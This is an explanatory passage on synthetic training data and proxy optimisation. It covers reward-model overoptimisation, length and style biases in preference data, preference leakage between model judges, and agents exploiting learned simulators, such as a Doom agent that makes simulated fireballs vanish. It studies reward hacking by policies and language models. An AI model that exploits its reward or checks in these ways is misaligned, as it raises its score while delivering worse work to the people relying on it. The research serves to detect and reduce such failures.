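A model that passes all these tests may still be no better than one trained without synthetic data. It should be compared with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the real examples with ordinary distortions. For a rare class, the baseline should also include simple ways of rebalancing the data, such as repeating the rare examples or using SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between similar real ones.

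The developer needs to train each version several times, because results vary with the random starting weights. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.6 could easily be chance. Some of the repeats should use a newly generated dataset, since each generated dataset is also a random sample. The developer should use a separate validation set to choose the generator and the share of synthetic data, because the best of ten attempts on the test set will look better than it is.

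A model that supplies test labels or scores outputs must be unrelated to the generator and should not have helped make or filter the training data. Otherwise, agreement with that model may be mistaken for improvement. This was the concern with ESMFold, which both selected protein training data and scored the resulting designs.

Finally, the test data must be real and come from the place where the model will be used. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a developer may have hundreds of labelled examples from there, enough for a test but not the thousands needed for training. Suppose a developer tests a baseline model and one trained with synthetic data on the same 400 patients, and the second model corrects 30 of the baseline's errors but makes 14 new ones. The gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7. If it had corrected 24 errors and made 20 new ones, the gain would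 be 1 point, with an interval of about −2 to 4, so the developer could not tell whether the synthetic data had helped. For a rare condition with only 20 patients in the test set, the gain would have to be much larger to be detected, because each patient counts for 5 points.

### Without data from the place of use

Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that has too few patient records to train a model, so it adds synthetic ones from a pretrained generator. Cross-validation on its own patients shows an improvement. When another clinic with different patients adopts the model, the improvement may disappear or turn into a loss. The hospital can't find this out in advance without representative data from the other clinic, and developers often turn to a generator because they lack such data. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. It affects any method meant to compensate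 for unrepresentative data, with or without a generator.

Two uses of synthetic data that reportedly worked differ in how their gains can be checked. Betker and colleagues trained image generators on machine-written captions and could confirm that the generators followed prompts better, because public benchmarks of detailed prompts already existed. Ktena and colleagues generated medical images for under-represented groups, using unlabelled images from the hospitals where the classifier would be used, and found more consistent accuracy across groups and sites. A hospital that copied this method would still need labelled local cases to check whether it worked there.

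Unlabelled data from the second site allow a conditional estimate. Lu and colleagues reweight road-test results so that the mix of traffic situations matches the target, and the same calculation works for patients. In this invented example, 80% of the first hospital's patients are under 65, compared with 40% of the second's.

| Training data | Error, under 65 | Error, 65 and over | First hospital overall | Second hospital, estimated |
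|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 5% | 15% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Real and synthetic | 4% | 16% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

The synthetic data help at the first hospital and slightly harm at the second, although the model's error for each age group is the same at both. The estimate assumes that every kind of patient at the second hospital also appears in the first hospital's test data, and that the model makes errors equally often on similar patients at both sites. A different scanner could break the second assumption by changing the error rate among patients of the same age. Lu and colleagues' procedure stops without reweighting when the two datasets are too easy to tell apart.

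Without data from the second hospital, the developer can still claim that the synthetic data reduced errors on patients like those in its own test set, if the baseline and repeated runs support this. It can also report that the model did not respond to particular artefacts in controlled tests. To claim that the synthetic data will help at the second hospital, the developer needs at least a small set of labelled cases from there.

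## Reward models exploited by the models trained against them

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no single correct answer to use as a label. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, record which one they choose, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a spurious feature, the policy can raise its score by producing more of that feature.

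### From pairs of answers to a reward

A reward model is often a pretrained language model with an extra output that gives a single number, a design described in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Let $R(x, y)$ be its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a person chooses the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)]}}.$$

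Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)\big]$$

over pairs in which people chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$. If the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no natural zero.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, and maximise

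$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. If every answer the new policy gives is 7.4 times as likely as it was before, the divergence is $\log 7.4$, or 2 nats. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

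*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes this penalty to limit overoptimisation. Overoptimisation occurs when further training against the reward model makes the answers worse.

A policy can also exploit a hand-written scoring rule. If a program counts as correct when it passes five fixed tests, a program that only stores the five expected outputs will pass. A better rule can close this loophole. A reward model's flaws, however, come from its training data and limited capacity, and its developers may not know what those flaws are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overoptimisation of a learned reward model as a special case of reward hacking.

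### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

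The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

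Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing them, so this example assumes $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$, when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. At $d = 3$ the gold score falls to 0.75, its value at $d = 1$, so choosing the best of 22,000 answers would do no better than choosing the best of 6. (One caption in the paper mislabels $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

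The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what the optimisation selected. These are the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked highest:

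| Best of | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer among the first ten and then discarded it for answers that the proxy overrated. Individual prompts do not follow the average curve closely, which is why the gold score recovers at the end. In the last row, the gold model itself scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows a limit of the method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

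### What changes the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold $\alpha$ constant across reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

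A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies.

The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

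Part of the shortfall would occur even if the reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both bell-shaped with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true reward of only 1, but this still rises with the proxy score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

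Collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce this problem. If the coefficients stayed the same across rounds, splitting a reinforcement learning run into $k$ rounds with a new reward model each time would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

The same rise and fall appears in other set-ups. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it with open models, but the best-of-$n$ effect was easy to see only with 25% label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

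### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

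$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the rest. On average, the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the data term is 8.7, so moving further than 8.7 nats from the original policy cannot raise the ceiling above $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as much data would raise it only to $4.7\sigma$. The bound limits the gain but doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall if training continues.

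Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better for the larger ones. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong in every case. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but no actual reinforcement learning or human preferences.

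### Answer length

Gao and colleagues measured how much the true reward fell but not which features caused the fall. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced one feature, length, from the preference data to the finished policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three kinds of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and synthetic pairs of conversational replies (RLCD).

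To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the reward before and after training within each band. If the policy had only learned to write more, the reward would rise overall but not within the bands. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length,

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{T} - 1\right|,$$

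where $T$ is a target between 120 and 250 tokens. The win rates show how often a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, chose the trained policy's answer over the original's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
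| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15.1%.

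The length formula matched the learned reward model on all three datasets, though longer answers alone can't explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty steers the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive answers.

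The preference data had only a mild bias towards length. The longer Stack answer was preferred in 59.6% of pairs, so a reward model that based its scores only on which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that answer $\log(0.596/0.404) = 0.39$ higher. But length is easy to detect, and the reward models learned little else with confidence. On most training pairs, they gave the two answers similar scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the pairs that the reward models got confidently wrong.

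Balancing the pairs so that longer answers won and lost equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it cut the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that beat the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation but left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, close to chance. On the synthetic RLCD pairs, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

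Another method paired a losing answer with an answer to a different question and labelled the losing answer the winner. This teaches the reward model that an answer must first be relevant. The method lowered the correlation on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. However, the resulting policies beat the standard policy only on Stack. They roughly tied with it on WebGPT and lost to it on RLCD.

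### Training on controlled pairs

A correlation with length can be misleading, because longer answers may also be more informative. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions are rewrites, comparing them keeps traces of rewriting from favouring one side.

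Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs for each of the five features. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, averaged across the features. The rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. People chose answers with lists often enough that rewarding lists usually matched the majority's choice.

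The reward models' training data may partly explain these choices. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (the features' average correlation with their choices was −0.12), while a reward model scored those versions higher (+0.36).

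Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. Disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the models' scores on a general benchmark held up. The method works only for features that developers have thought of, and a rule that lists always lose would be wrong when a list is the best answer.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to make reward models robust without listing the spurious features. Some of its training pairs differ in a real quality, such as factual accuracy. Others match a question with two answers that don't address it, and are labelled as ties. A reward model that gives points for bullet lists regardless of content would get these ties wrong. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation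 of an answer into factors that should affect the reward and factors, such as length and style, that should not. Both methods need some training signal to tell the two kinds of factor apart, and length can belong to either.

Developers also use general language models as judges by asking them which answer is better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trains such judges on pairs of answers with added superficial cues and rewards them for picking the better answer despite the cues. The training starts from a teacher model's written judgements, so the judge could inherit the teacher's biases.

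### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to average them. It proves that a policy's gain carries over to the true reward if the reward model is close to the true reward on average, and an ensemble can be closer than its members.

The benefit depends on how much of the error the members share. In a simple model, each reward model's error on an answer is a common part $u$ plus an individual part $v_j$, all independent. For an average of $k$ reward models, the variance of the error is

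$$\operatorname{Var}(u) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{k}.$$

If the two parts are equal, four reward models remove 37.5% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between the members can't reveal the common part, because it shifts all their scores together. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of safety will miss these errors. The paper makes an exception for errors that raise the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, because these don't change which answer wins.

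Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, and that they worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the values of publicly available reward models differ systematically according to their base model. This offers a partial explanation, since the members of an ensemble built on one base model would share that model's bias.

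Mixing base models does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths problems, using the average judgement of four models from different developers as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

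### Preferences written or judged by models

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also use synthetic preference data, in which a language model writes the answers, chooses between them, or does both. Traces of that model can then influence the reward.

For the RLCD pairs, for example, a model wrote one answer normally and another with a prompt such as an instruction to be unhelpful, and the normal answer was labelled the winner without anyone comparing the two. Anything else that the instruction changed, including length, therefore also predicts the label. The reward model reached 80% accuracy on these pairs, its best result on the three datasets, but nobody knows how much of that came from recognising helpfulness. A similar risk arises if a strong model writes the winning answers and a weak one writes the losing answers, because a reward model could then learn to identify the writer.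 The security-label detector's mistakes affected only its own output, but such a reward model would train a policy to imitate the stronger model's habits. Student models can pick up a teacher's style by imitation without its accuracy, and here the reward would reinforce that style.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, provide the closest evidence. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, and then used the three models as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$ in comparisons with the student of model $j$, and let $A_i = (W_{ii} + W_{ij})/2$. The leakage score for two models is

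$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right].$$

The score is 20% if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, and zero if the judges agree. For students built on Mistral 7B, it averaged 23.6% over two benchmarks for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student model, so the bias is strong for some pairs of judges and absent for others.

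The remaining tests used GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| Relation between data and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Judge's student wrote the training answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the writer | 8.9% |
| Judge is an older relative of the writer | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between training answers (DPO) | 5.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to synthetic preferences. The students first trained on human-written data, and the judges then only chose between pairs of answers. Each student still did somewhat better with the judge that had trained it than with the other judge. This difference is a small version of the gap between proxy and gold scores, with the other judge serving as the gold model. A score of 5.2% from a single pair of students is weak evidence of how large the difference typically is.

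The judges did not seem to recognise their own students. They identified them 30–53% of the time, about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so each student's text did contain traces of its teacher.

To find out which traces influenced the judges, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers before they were judged. The GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was neutralised, to 9.8% when the format was neutralised, and to 11.2% when only the wording was changed. These drops indicate that style and format were part of what the judges rewarded, though the rewriting model may have added a style of its own.

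Li and colleagues tested judges that compare finished models, not reward models in reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the choices of a judge with this bias would push the policy towards the favoured style throughout training, whereas the judge itself would distort a leaderboard only once. Mixing in other data reduces the leakage, but there is no safe threshold, since the leakage score rose steadily with the share of answers that came from the judge. The most effective correction they tried adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples. On human-labelled pairs, it reduced GPT-4's tendency to err in favour of its own students from 17.8 points to 7.3.

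## Flawed training data and flawed rewards compared

Flawed data and flawed rewards often occur together, as when a reward model learns from a biased judge, but they do harm in different ways. A model trained on flawed data learns from a fixed set of examples, while a policy trained on a flawed reward keeps producing new answers and learns to produce more of whatever scores well.

In an invented example, one answer in every 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. If a developer trains a student model on randomly chosen answers, 0.1% of its training data has the flaw. If the developer instead samples 1,000 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one of them has the flaw is

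$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

so about 63% of the chosen answers will have it.

The table compares the two failures. The comparison is inferred from experiments that tested either flawed data or flawed rewards, not the two side by side.

| | Flawed training data | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error sits | In the examples or their labels | In the function that scores outputs |
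| Does anything search for errors? | No, the downstream model fits the examples it gets | Yes, training favours answers that the reward model overrates |
| Effect of more training | A closer fit to the same errors | New outputs, less like those the reward model learned from |
| Misleading score | Accuracy on test data with the same artefact, or an average that hides a failing class | The reward itself |
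| How the failure shows | A gap between synthetic and real test data, or between classes | The reward rises while an independent measure falls |
| Typical remedy | Correct the examples, or balance real and synthetic ones within each class | Collect new comparisons, or limit how far the policy moves |

The division is not perfectly sharp, because a developer who tries ten generators and keeps the one with the best test score is also searching, though only among ten options.

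### Which remedies carry over

Controlled tests help with both failures. A test for flawed training data can use images that break the link between source and class, and a test for flawed rewards can use answers rewritten to change only their jargon. Auditing the training data also helps with both, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists such audits among the remedies for reward hacking.

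Correcting a known flaw is less dependable for rewards than for training data. Once a wrong label is corrected, further training doesn't bring the error back. But if a developer removes a reward model's preference for length, the policy may still exploit the reward model's preference for lists, or a flaw that nobody has noticed. The developer has to keep checking for such exploits as the policy changes.

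### Are they the same phenomenon?

In both failures, a developer optimises a measurable proxy that then diverges from the real goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Flawed training data and flawed rewards are most closely linked in the training of the reward model itself. A reward model is a downstream model whose labels are people's choices, so if it learns that people choose longer answers, length is a spurious feature like any other. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that reward hacking in language models often stems from spurious correlations in the preference data.

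Both failures can also meet the same formal definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) compares the true value $J$ of a policy with its value $\tilde{J}$ under a proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi).$$

The definition concerns policies, but one can extend it to any trained model. The two versions of PiFold fit the extended definition, because the one trained on predicted protein structures did better than the other on predicted structures but worse on measured ones.

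However, the definition is easy to meet. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that two reward functions that rank policies differently almost always put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof needs only mild conditions, such as a set of policies that includes small variations. Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, including many that do no harm. A proxy can meet the definition even if training never finds the policy that it wrongly ranks higher.

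The best argument against treating flawed data and flawed rewards as the same failure is that optimisation changes how much an error matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even when the proxy and the true reward had a significant positive correlation. By contrast, a weak correlation between source and class did little harm to the heart-scan classifiers. A developer can often roughly estimate the damage when 1% of a dataset is wrong, but the damage from a reward model that is wrong about 1% of answers depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against it.

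The two failures have a common cause but develop differently and need different safeguards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) groups reward hacking with the exploitation of learned simulators as "proxy hacking". That grouping fits better than pairing reward hacking with flawed training data, because in both cases a policy searches for errors.

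### The discriminator as a learned reward

A GAN can produce both failures. Its generator first learns to raise the discriminator's score, and the generator's output may then become training data for another model.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, made the comparison with rewards exact for one kind of GAN. In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer infers a cost from examples of expert behaviour and trains a policy to keep that cost low. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the learned cost. Finn and colleagues gave the discriminator the form

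$$D(x) = \frac{e^{-c(x)}/Z}{e^{-c(x)}/Z + q(x)},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities $e^{-c(x)}/Z$ add up to 1. The generator's loss then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[-\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[c(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log q(x)] + \log Z.$$

The generator minimises the first term by maximising $-c(x)$, which is a learned reward. The second term favours variety. In this form, the generator is a policy whose reward comes from the discriminator.

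The equivalence holds only if the developer can calculate $q(x)$ and build it into the discriminator. Ordinary GANs, including the CycleGAN that translated brain scans, don't provide $q(x)$, so the comparison is looser for them.

The translator that drew tumours into healthy brains still fits the usual meaning of reward hacking, because it raised its score without translating the scans correctly. But the discriminator was correct to treat a healthy brain as good evidence that an image was fake, because every real scan in its target collection showed a tumour. A better discriminator would have increased the pressure to add tumours, whereas larger reward models reduced overoptimisation.

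New comparisons would not have helped either, because GAN training already updates the discriminator on the generator's latest output. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes a similar process for rewards in inverse reinforcement learning. The problem was the choice of target collection, so the developer has to change that collection or what the discriminator compares, for example by also showing it the source scan.

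If someone then trains a tumour detector on these scans with their original labels, the generator is no longer being optimised, and the detector fits the errors in its training data. The study of night-time driving comes closest to showing both stages. Its translation models added traffic lights that weren't there, and detectors then scored worse on real traffic lights.

### An agent trained inside a simulated game

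The second mixed case is an agent trained in a learned simulator, also called a world model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a level of the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the agent's move to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. This second network served as a simulator of the game, and an evolutionary search adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive in it as long as possible. The researchers then tested the controller in the real game.

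In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could read the simulator's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways a simulation can differ from reality: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to, and the reward. In the Doom level, survival was the right thing to reward. The tricks worked because the simulator produced the wrong outcomes for the agent's moves.

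*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares simulator errors with reward hacking. Suppose a worse policy scores higher than a better one in a simulator. The paper constructs a reward that gives points for the situations the worse policy reaches more often than the better one does. This reward produces the same wrong ranking in the true environment, so any exploitation of a simulator has a counterpart in reward hacking. But some reward hacking has no counterpart in simulator exploitation. For example, if an agent earns a point for pressing button A whatever happens next, simulator errors can't change the ranking of policies, but mistakenly rewarding button B can.

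### Why randomness helped

Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator predicts several possible outcomes with their probabilities and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random this choice is. It changes each probability $p_k$ to

$$p_k(\tau) = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

As a simplified example, suppose a monster has a 10% chance of firing. At a temperature of 1.15 the chance rises to 13%, and at 0.10 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

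The table shows average survival in time steps, with the standard deviation. The real scores come from 100 games per setting.

| Temperature | Simulated game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| *Random moves* | – | 210 ± 108 |

A developer who chose the temperature with the highest simulated score would pick 0.10, but at that setting the agent did slightly worse in the real game than one making random moves.

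The failure at 0.10 looks more like flawed data than exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so it had no need to find a trick. The simulator left out the danger, much as some translators left out tumours, so the agent got no practice at dodging.

Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made exploitation harder. A trick for making a fireball vanish depends on a particular response from the simulator, so it fails more often when the response varies. Dodging still works when the fireballs move less predictably. But at a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the agent learned less, and its score in the real game fell.

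The best temperature was 1.15, but its score may overstate how well it performs because it is the highest of five. The table also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Choosing the temperature this way requires access to the real game, which a simulator is often meant to replace.

### Learned simulators for robots

Researchers now use video generators to simulate robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes training a policy in such a simulator from using a generator as a "data engine" that supplies examples. In a simulator, the generated data depend on the current policy, and errors compound along the paths the policy takes.

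Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their simulator sometimes showed a successful grasp where the real robot would have missed. A separate classifier judged success from the generated frames, so an error in the simulator could become a false reward. During training, the success rate in the simulator could keep rising while the rate on LIBERO, a robotics benchmark, lagged behind. (LIBERO stands in for reality in this test, but it is itself a simulation.)

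To reduce the mismatch, they updated the simulator with recordings of the partly trained policy. They also started some simulated runs near the point where the robot tended to fail, which left less time for errors to build up. The table gives average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Simulator's training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training in the simulator | 50.0% |
| 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
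| 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the updated one | 82.5% |
| The same, with every run started from the beginning | 79.7% |

An extra 1,000 recordings of the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 recordings of the updated policy added 6.7. This fits the idea that a simulator's errors matter most in the situations the current policy reaches, though the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs.

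The benefit of shorter runs also has some support in theory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, which limits how far ahead a policy can plan before the simulator might seriously misjudge it. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's prediction and reality for any situation and action. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the simulator and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ points each, provided that the horizon is at most

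$$H = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error $\delta$ of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it only to 101. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular simulator may remain reliable for longer.

Kua and Song's bound for classifiers trained on generated images also uses total variation distance, but it compares whole collections of images, so an error in a few images has little effect. The bound for a simulator uses the largest error in any situation, because a policy may learn to reach that situation repeatedly.

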